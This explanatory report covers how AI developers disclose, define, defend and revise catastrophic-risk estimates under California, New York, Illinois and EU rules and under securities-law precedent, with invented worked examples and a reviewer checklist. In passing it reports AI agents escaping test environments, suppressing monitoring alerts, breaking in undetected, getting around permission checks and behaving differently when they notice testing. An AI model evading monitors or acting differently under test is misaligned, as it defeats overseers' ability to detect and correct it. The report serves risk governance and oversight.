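California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

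Fifty casualties is far below the scale of the COVID-like events in Anthropic's weapons thresholds. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 in 10,000 and of a chemical attack that injures more than 50 people at 1 in 50. If its own definition of catastrophe covers only the pandemic, it could call the risk "very low" even though the risk under California's definition is 200 times higher. A developer that uses the word "catastrophic" should therefore say whose definition it is using.

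"Foreseeable and material" is also hard to apply, because neither word is defined by a number. A developer might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance immaterial and conclude that it has no catastrophic risk to describe, even though few people would call that chance immaterial if the harm could kill millions.

Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says they can do this in a system card. They must also send a state agency summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The agency receives these summaries in confidence because lawmakers removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

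SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. As the bill progressed, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The European rules allow fines of up to 3% of annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year could be fined up to $300 million.

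New York's RAISE Act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The official text from the New York State Senate excludes risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use the common marginal-risk argument that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

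Illinois went further with SB 315. The act requires summaries to be machine-readable and, from 1 January 2028, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework, and could approve that compliance without judging whether a risk rating of "very low" is right. But if a developer promised in its framework to give a probability range and a list of doubts with every rating, the auditor could check that it had given both.

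None of the three states appears to require developers to give a probability or to state how uncertain they are.

| Rules | What large developers report about risk | Express duty to state uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers | Yes for forecasts of the next tier and for how people will use the model; for the risk estimate, mainly through the safety margin |
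| California, SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and their results | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A transparency report, and summaries of internal-use assessments every three months | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Machine-readable summaries of assessments and their results | None |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. If several large developers began to publish probability ranges, the others would face some pressure to do the same, but they would have no legal duty to do so.

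Readers who feel misled have little direct recourse under these laws. Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Wilson Sonsini. California does let covered employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for whistleblowing. That right matters for risk ratings because staff who disagreed with a published rating are the people most likely to know that it left out serious disagreement.

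### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that developers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. So even in Europe, where the code permits a one-word risk estimate, developers need to be able to explain that estimate when the AI Office asks.

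The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it asked on Friday 6 November, while Bloomberg's sources said it asked in October. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

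Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January and could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A developer's safety claims can therefore lead to a lawsuit under general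 business law, where SB 53's $1 million cap may not protect the developer. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's complaint calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The court has not yet decided the case.

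As reported, neither the lawsuit nor the Commission's questions depend on how a developer worded a probability. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have issued guidance on such wording since October. Guidance from California could have a wide effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter for AI governance well outside California.

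### When an honest opinion misleads

Developers can look to American securities law to see how a court might judge a risk rating, because judges there have long had to decide when a company's optimism misleads investors. The comparison is only an analogy, since securities law protects people who buy shares, and a court could interpret SB 53 differently.

The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

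The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it described three ways an opinion can still create liability. The speaker may not believe it. The sentence may contain a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it uses a technology its rivals lack, but the rivals have it too. Or the company may omit facts about what it knew or how it reached the opinion, and those facts may conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. The Court's examples include a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite.

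Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "We assess the risk of catastrophe from this model as very low." If the staff who wrote it privately thought the risk was high, they have misstated their opinion. If they add "because our filters check every request", and the filters were off for some users, they have made a false statement of fact, even if they sincerely believe the risk is very low.

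The harder cases involve omissions. "We assess" suggests that the assessment was as thorough as the seriousness of the question required. If the rating came from a half-hour meeting or from 20 test prompts, the phrase gives a false impression of the work behind it. The statement could also mislead readers if it omits that the team responsible for biological risks advised against the rating and that executives overruled the team.

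But a developer doesn't have to mention every doubt. The Court said that investors know opinions often involve weighing conflicting facts, so leaving out a fact that weighs against the opinion isn't necessarily misleading. In its example, a company needn't disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

Counting experts in this way works less well for rare catastrophes, because a few worried experts can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose six assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a seventh puts it at 25%. The average is about 3.7%, which is 37 times the majority's estimate. The developer can reasonably set the seventh answer aside if that assessor misunderstood the question, but readers need to know about it if that assessor is the only one who has worked with the pathogen. A developer that does only what the law requires might leave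 this disagreement out, so it should ask whether including the dissent would change the label or the decision.

The Court also expected investors to read a statement in context, including any hedges and disclaimers. If the developer writes "three of our ten assessors thought the risk was substantially higher" next to the label, it has probably dealt with the omission. A remark in an appendix that the assessment "involved a range of views" would help much less, because that is true of almost any assessment.

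The analogy is imperfect, and the differences could help either side. *Omnicare* interpreted a section of the Securities Act that can make a company liable for an innocent omission from its share-offering documents. SB 53 is more lenient because it exempts statements made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable. A developer that sincerely believed a risk was "very low" but had hardly investigated it might therefore not qualify for the exemption.

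Securities law may apply directly to some developers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so statements in its risk reports could now matter to investors as well as regulators.

### Forecasts and cautionary language

A risk rating is partly a forecast, and American law gives companies extra protection when they make forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company generally isn't liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" with it. These must name important factors that could make the actual result differ from the forecast. This safe harbour doesn't cover statements of present fact or statements made in an initial public offering.

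"We assess the risk as very low" is a prediction, but it also implies claims about the present, such as that the safeguards work and the tests were adequate. The safe harbour would at most protect the prediction. If the developer knew that a safeguard was switched off, warnings about future uncertainty would not protect the implied claim that the safeguards work.

The cautionary language also has to be specific. "AI is a new technology and all assessments are uncertain" would fit any model. A reader learns much more from "our rating assumes that the model behaves the same outside tests, and in 4% of test runs it mentioned being tested". A regulator following the old environmental rule on missing information would also have asked for this kind of sentence.

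A company can mislead readers by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. According to the shareholders, it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Similarly, a developer whose agents have already disabled monitoring shouldn't write that future agents "may" learn to do so. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed a problem of this kind in October. OpenAI was right to present it as something that had happened.

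### Whether liability rewards vagueness

Some people worry, with good reason, that a ban on misleading statements will lead developers to say less about catastrophic risk, or to say it less clearly. An undefined "very low" is harder to prove false than a specific claim such as "below 1 in 1,000 a year". Courts in securities cases often dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable under the main rule against misleading investors for simply saying nothing about a subject, but can be liable for telling a half-truth.

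California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, but they can keep the summaries short, and their executives can avoid the subject in interviews. The case against OpenAI may encourage them to say less. According to Associated Press, the complaint cites the company's own reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI's lack of transparency, so publishing less would carry a legal risk too.

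The Supreme Court considered the same worry in *Omnicare* and rejected it. It reasoned that companies have strong reasons to keep talking because they want to sell things, and that they can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The first point applies only partly to AI developers, who have a commercial reason to tell customers that their models are safe but less reason to explain how sure they are. The second point applies fully, since developers can always add their reasons and doubts.

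Defining an estimate also helps a developer in a dispute. If the developer never says what "very low" means, its opponents can propose a meaning, and a judge may find that ordinary readers took it to mean "practically impossible". With a published range, both sides can argue about whether the evidence supported it. SB 53's good-faith exception also favours a developer that recorded its reasoning at the time, because it can show why its statement was reasonable.

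A catastrophe discredits a very low risk estimate more than a moderate one. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 99% chance that a developer's estimate is right and a 1% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 a year. Then a catastrophe happens within the year. If the developer had estimated the annual risk at 1 in a million, the investigator should now be about 99% sure that it was really 1 in 100. If the developer had estimated 1 in 1,000, the investigator should be only about 9% sure of that. So developers who publish numbers expose themselves to criticism mostly when they are overconfident, and a developer with weak evidence can protect itself by giving a higher or wider estimate.

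A defined and qualified estimate is probably easier to defend in court than a vague label. But a company's lawyers also want to avoid being sued, and the vague label may still be better for that. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of statement under an AI law, so developers have to guess, and those worried about lawsuits will probably choose the vague label.

Lawmakers could change this by giving AI developers a safe harbour of their own. It would protect an estimate that turned out to be wrong if the developer had defined the harm and the period, given a probability range, and disclosed its evidence, its main doubts and any serious dissent. It should protect only estimates that the developer believed, whereas some courts have read the securities safe harbour as protecting even a forecast that the company knew to be false, provided that the warnings beside it were good enough.

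## Putting the statement together and revising it

The coding-agent company can now write a complete uncertainty statement, because it has an estimate for a defined harm, a bound from its tests and a view of how likely its argument is to be wrong. A customer reading the system card wants the estimate and its main weakness in a few sentences, while a reviewer of the safety case needs every assumption. The company should write the full statement for the safety case first and then shorten it for the system card, so that the two agree.

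### A complete statement for the coding agent

Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent on 1 August 2026. It could write in the system card:

"In the year from 1 August 2026, we expect our agent to permanently destroy customer data worth over $1 million, without authorisation, about 12 times in 2 million tasks. This is a weighted average of two cases. We expect 1 to 4 losses if our safety argument is sound, and about 200 if our permission check has a serious gap, which we think is 5% likely. Our evidence is limited, because our tests alone can't rule out 2,000 losses a year and we are still investigating one way around the check. About half the losses would fall on the 40 customers who keep no backups, and we haven't shown that the agent is safe enough for them."

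The table gives the fuller entry for the safety case, for an invented company with invented figures. Most of the figures come from earlier sections, but the dissent, the withheld material and the effect of new evidence appear here for the first time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent permanently destroys customer data that would cost over $1 million to recreate, without authorisation, by mistake or otherwise. We cover leaks, smaller losses and attacks by outsiders separately. |
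| Exposure and period | 4,000 customers and 2 million tasks, from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2027, with the permission check on for every task. |
| Estimate and range | An average of 12 losses: 1 to 4 if our argument is sound (95% likely), about 200 if the check has a serious gap (5% likely). |
| What the range covers and omits | It covers doubt about how much customers use the agent and about the check. It omits faulty updates that hit many customers at once, and assumes that any gap stays open all year. |
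| Confidence and grounds | Limited. Our 3,000 clean test tasks, drawn at random from customers' June requests, give a 95% upper limit of 2,000 losses a year. The lower estimate rests on the design of the check and our staff's judgement. |
| Evidence against | Outside reviewers found two ways around the check, and we have closed only one. The agent mentioned being tested in 4% of test runs, so it may behave differently in real use. |
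| Dissent | Six of our seven assessors put the chance of a serious gap at 2.5% on average. The seventh, who designed the check, put it at 20%, which would mean about 42 losses a year. |
| Withheld, and who saw it | We withheld how the open way around the check works, because attackers could use it. The outside reviewers have seen it. They agree with withholding it and consider it important to the estimate. |
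| What would change the estimate | Closing the remaining way around the check would cut the chance of a gap to about 2% and the average to about 6. A single loss in the first week would raise the average above 20, the most we will tolerate. |

The dissent could change the decision. The average exceeds the company's limit of 20 once the chance of a gap is above about 9%, and the seventh assessor's figure is more than twice that. If the company had written only that "views ranged", readers would not have known to ask why the person who designed the check trusted it least.

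The entry on withheld material follows a practice some developers have begun. Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to give a brief reason. In a full external review, the reviewer must also judge whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers also explain what role the withheld evidence plays in the argument.

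Readers also need to know the terms on which the reviewers worked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. It then disclosed that any company could have left the exercise silently. It also disclosed that METR had held back some unflattering claims because it couldn't firmly defend them and they mattered little to its main assessment. Without these disclosures, a reader might have taken the project for a full audit.

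### Repairing a vague sentence

Authors more often have to revise an existing sentence than write a new one. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic considered whether its models might act on their own, against its intentions, in ways that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. It called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The revision below uses invented figures, not Anthropic's.

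The first step is to define the harm, because "contribute significantly" is too vague to check. The author could write "a model deliberately tampers with our systems, and this leads to an incident that kills more than 1,000 people". The pilot drew mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, so the author can use that date to set the exposure and period. The claim can cover only models in use on that day and tampering within the next six months, but include resulting deaths at any time.

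"Very low" then needs a number. In an earlier example, the risk was 1 in 10,000 if the argument was sound and 1 in 100 if it wasn't, which gave about 1 in 900 for an author who was 90% sure of the argument. "Not completely negligible" probably means that the company intends to keep working on the risk, so the author should say what it will do. With the remaining fields added, the result is:

"We estimate a 1 in 900 chance that a model in use on 20 August 2025 deliberately tampers with our systems within six months, and that this eventually leads to an incident killing more than 1,000 people. The chance is 1 in 10,000 if our argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't, and we are 90% sure that it is. These figures are judgements and leave out tampering at other companies. Our argument depends on our noticing tampering, and our monitoring missed 3 of 20 attempts we planted. One of our two review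 teams would put the risk ten times higher. We withheld details of the monitoring, which both teams saw. We will repeat the exercise every month, and will revise the estimate if the monitoring misses more than 3 attempts or we find any real tampering."

An author who can't defend any of these probabilities can delete them and say so, and the rest of the statement will still be far more useful than the original sentence.

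### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find many faults in a risk statement before examining any evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). They thought the case was much more explicit than most public justifications. But DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

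DeepMind listed reasons why its argument might fail, which is good practice, but didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. It also didn't assess its confidence in the top-level claim. The checklist covers these faults and others from earlier sections.

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined harm | Two readers could disagree about whether a past incident counts | A definition that settles the case |
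| No exposure or period | The author gives no amount of use and no end date | Both, and what would end the claim's validity early |
| A label with no range | "Very low" has no figure beside it | The range the author had in mind |
| A bound tighter than the tests allow | The claimed rate is below 3 divided by the number of independent clean trials, and the author cites no other evidence | The bound from the test alone, and the grounds for going lower |
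| Uncertainty folded into the label | The author raises a label "due to uncertainty" or "out of caution" | The estimate and the confidence separately |
| A blanket disclaimer | The sentence would be equally true of any company's model | The assumption most likely to fail |
| Open doubts with no size | The author lists limitations without saying how much each one matters | The estimate if each doubt turns out to be right |
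| Missing dissent | "We assess" comes with no count of assessors | The individual answers |
| Unexplained redactions | The author doesn't say whether the hidden text matters | An outside reviewer's view of its importance |

The fourth check takes seconds. If a developer claims a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 but cites only 500 test tasks with no failures, those results support an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 60 times the claimed rate.

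Reviewers should run these checks before the slower work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, so they spent much of their time reconstructing missing material. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what it lacked. They also recommend that reviewers identify the weakest parts themselves before reading the developer's own list, because the list might limit what they look for.

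### Revising the statement

A new AI system can make an estimate obsolete within months, so the developer should date and number each version and keep the old ones available. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a new version, because after an incident, staff under pressure can usually find a reason why the old estimate still holds.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left the question of when and how to update a safety case after deployment to further research, and developers have only partly answered it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises one company for allowing updates to its safety cases after release, but notes that the company could say more about what would make an update necessary.

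Anthropic's policy is more definite. Between regular risk reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But both triggers concern new models, so if a safeguard fails, Anthropic can generally wait for the next regular report, which could be six months away. A failed safeguard should also trigger an update, because it can change an estimate as much as a new model can.

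Developers who build on another company's model need a further trigger for revising the statement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may change the model without notice, so the system the developer assessed may no longer be the one in use. The paper proposes linking safety claims to live measurements and storing each checked version in a registry, where overseers can trace the changes.

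The coding-agent company can calculate one of its triggers from its own statement. In the first week, it should expect about 0.04 losses if its argument is sound (2 ÷ 52) and nearly 4 if the permission check has a serious gap (200 ÷ 52). Starting from a 5% chance of a gap, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Losses in the first week | Chance of a serious gap | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|---|
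| None | 0.1% | About 2 |
| One | 10% | About 23 |
| Two | 92% | About 184 |

One loss would raise the average above the company's limit of 20, so the company can promise before the release to suspend the agent if a loss occurs. A week without losses would justify lowering the average from 12 to about 2, but only if the losses are independent and the company would notice any loss within the week.

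Developers can't assume they will detect a loss promptly. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its models' break-ins happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. A company with monitoring that slow should raise its risk estimate as soon as it finds a loss, but wait months before treating a lack of detected losses as evidence of lower risk.

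#### Three reasons for one change

Each revision should also give the reason for the change. Suppose the average in the company's next statement rises from 12 losses a year to 18. The likelihood may have risen because customers now give the agent 3 million tasks a year instead of 2 million (12 × 1.5 = 18). Or the company may have less confidence in its argument. If reviewers find another way around the check and the company raises the chance of a serious gap from 5% to 8%, the average is again about 18 (0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 200). Or the company may have widened the definition to include losses above $500,000, which are 1.5 times as common as the losses it counted before.

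The company should respond differently in each case. If use has grown, it may need more insurance. If the check is in doubt, it should investigate. If only the definition has changed, it just needs to recalculate last year's figure under the new definition, which would also give 18. A reader who saw only "12" and "18" might demand an investigation when the company had only widened its definition.

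*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, interprets the rating for automated research as staying at "low" but with "noticeably less conviction", because Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. But increased uncertainty did move the misalignment rating, from "very low" to "low". On that reading, doubt changed one label but not the other, so readers can't use the labels to track either the risk or the confidence.

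A developer may also find that an old estimate was wrong when it was published. The Next Web reports that Anthropic downgraded a February verdict in its August report, after discovering that filters had been off for some contractors. People will keep finding and quoting the older report, so the developer should add a dated correction to it as well.

### Scoring a developer's record

A series of dated forecasts lets outsiders judge how far to trust the forecaster. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

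| Forecast for the next quarter (invented) | Probability | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets around the permission check at least once | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Outside testers find a new way around the check | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The next model solves over half of a set of hacking tasks | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Monitoring fails for more than a day | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

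The average is 0.275, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time, and most of it comes from the last forecast. Four forecasts are too few to judge anyone, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A longer record can give much stronger evidence. Suppose a developer gave 10% to each of 30 unrelated events and nine of them happened. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of nine or more happening would be about 1 in 500.

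Scoring can't test the claims that matter most. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of five years without one is 99.5% if that estimate is right and 77% if the true annual risk is 1 in 20, so five such years would barely distinguish the two. A developer that claimed the risk was zero would get a perfect Brier score every year until a catastrophe happened. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to set a 95% upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the annual risk.

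Developers should therefore also publish predictions that outsiders can check before the next report, such as:

- **Incident rates:** "We see a 70% chance of fewer than five confirmed ways around the permission check by 31 December."
- **Safeguard failures:** "We see a 90% chance that our filters will run on at least 99.9% of requests in every month until the next report."
- **Next-model capabilities:** "We see a 60% chance that our next model will solve over half the tasks in version 2 of this benchmark, with one attempt at each."

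A developer with a good record on these could still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe, which may depend on quite different things. But a bad record would be a warning, particularly if the developer kept overrating its own safeguards.

#### What is known about forecasting records

No AI developer appears to have published a scored record of its own risk forecasts. Anthropic's policy comes close in some respects. Each report must cover how the company's safeguards changed or fell short since the previous report, whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable, and which of its public safety goals it missed. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to compare its earlier risk estimates with what happened.

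The available evidence mostly concerns outside forecasters, who have often underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and that many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Models beat those expectations. A developer that relied on similar forecasts to decide when it needed stronger safeguards would have added them late.

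Developers could copy the kind of dated prediction that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In February 2025 they forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and that simpler agents would solve 54%. They chose their forecasting method after testing six on the past scores of 38 models, and warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it ignored gains from longer computation. To use the Brier score, they would also have needed a probability, such as a 70% chance of exceeding 80%.

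In a forecast like this, the forecaster should specify the benchmark version, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and who will decide the result. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that versions of a benchmark didn't always use the same scale and that testing procedures changed. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, so a forecast that left out the scoring rule could have been judged either right or wrong.

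Developers could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions or by not looking for incidents. Outsiders can prevent the first problem by choosing the questions themselves. To correct for missed incidents, a developer can plant harmless fake ones and count how many its monitoring catches. If it catches 40 of 50 planted incidents and finds 8 real ones, the true number of real incidents is probably nearer 10, or higher if they are harder to spot than the planted ones.

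### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of very rare disasters. In fiscal year 2025, the NRC found no event at a commercial nuclear plant serious enough to report to Congress as an "abnormal occurrence". That is reassuring but gives the NRC little to learn from, so it also studies precursors, events that removed some of the protection against damage to a reactor's core.

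*Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how NRC staff read every event report that plants must file, discard the minor ones and calculate how close the rest came to core damage. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they estimate the chance that it would lead to core damage. If equipment was out of order, they estimate how much this raised the chance while it lasted. An equipment failure counts as a precursor if that increase is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold can be higher for other events. The NRC also uses these figures to define its ratings of inspection findings, so "very low safety significance" means less than 1 in a million.

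Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes how 165 event reports in 2024 led to 24 detailed analyses. The NRC identified 10 precursors, including one that no plant had reported this way. When a reactor in Texas lost outside power that July, for example, its emergency generators started, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. The NRC counted 74 precursors over ten years, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began.

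But a simple count of near misses can mislead. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An AI developer that reported only the number of incidents could announce an improvement in a year with fewer incidents, even if one of them nearly became a catastrophe.

Hunter also takes the absence of any significant upward trend as a sign that plants' risk management works, but with only about seven precursors a year, a moderate rise could easily go undetected. He notes that emergency generator failures have increased recently, with 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record. That trend isn't statistically significant either.

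The programme also assesses risk whether or not anyone was at fault. After an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC found that no deficiency by the operator had caused the failure. It still calculated the risk, counted the failure as a precursor for both reactors and published the final figures in the next annual report. AI developers should likewise calculate, record and publish the risk when a model nearly causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, because the next such event could cause harm.

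The coding-agent company could use near misses to check its estimate without waiting for disasters. Suppose that in one quarter the permission check fails to stop three dangerous deletions, but customers notice and cancel them. The company thinks customers would miss one such deletion in ten. The check stops another 20, and the company thinks one in a hundred deletions like these would get past the check and cause a loss. The expected number of losses is then 0.5 a quarter (3 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.01), or 2 a year, which matches the estimate for a sound argument. If the total were 5 a quarter, the company would know it was at its limit of 20 a year, perhaps before losing any data.

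The "one time in ten" is the weak point, because the NRC calculates such figures with detailed models of each plant, while an AI developer would mostly have to guess what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed. The developer can improve on a guess by testing the last safeguard directly, for instance by showing customers harmless fake deletions and counting how many they approve. Until it has such data, it should publish each near miss with a description of what stopped it, so that readers can estimate for themselves how close it came.
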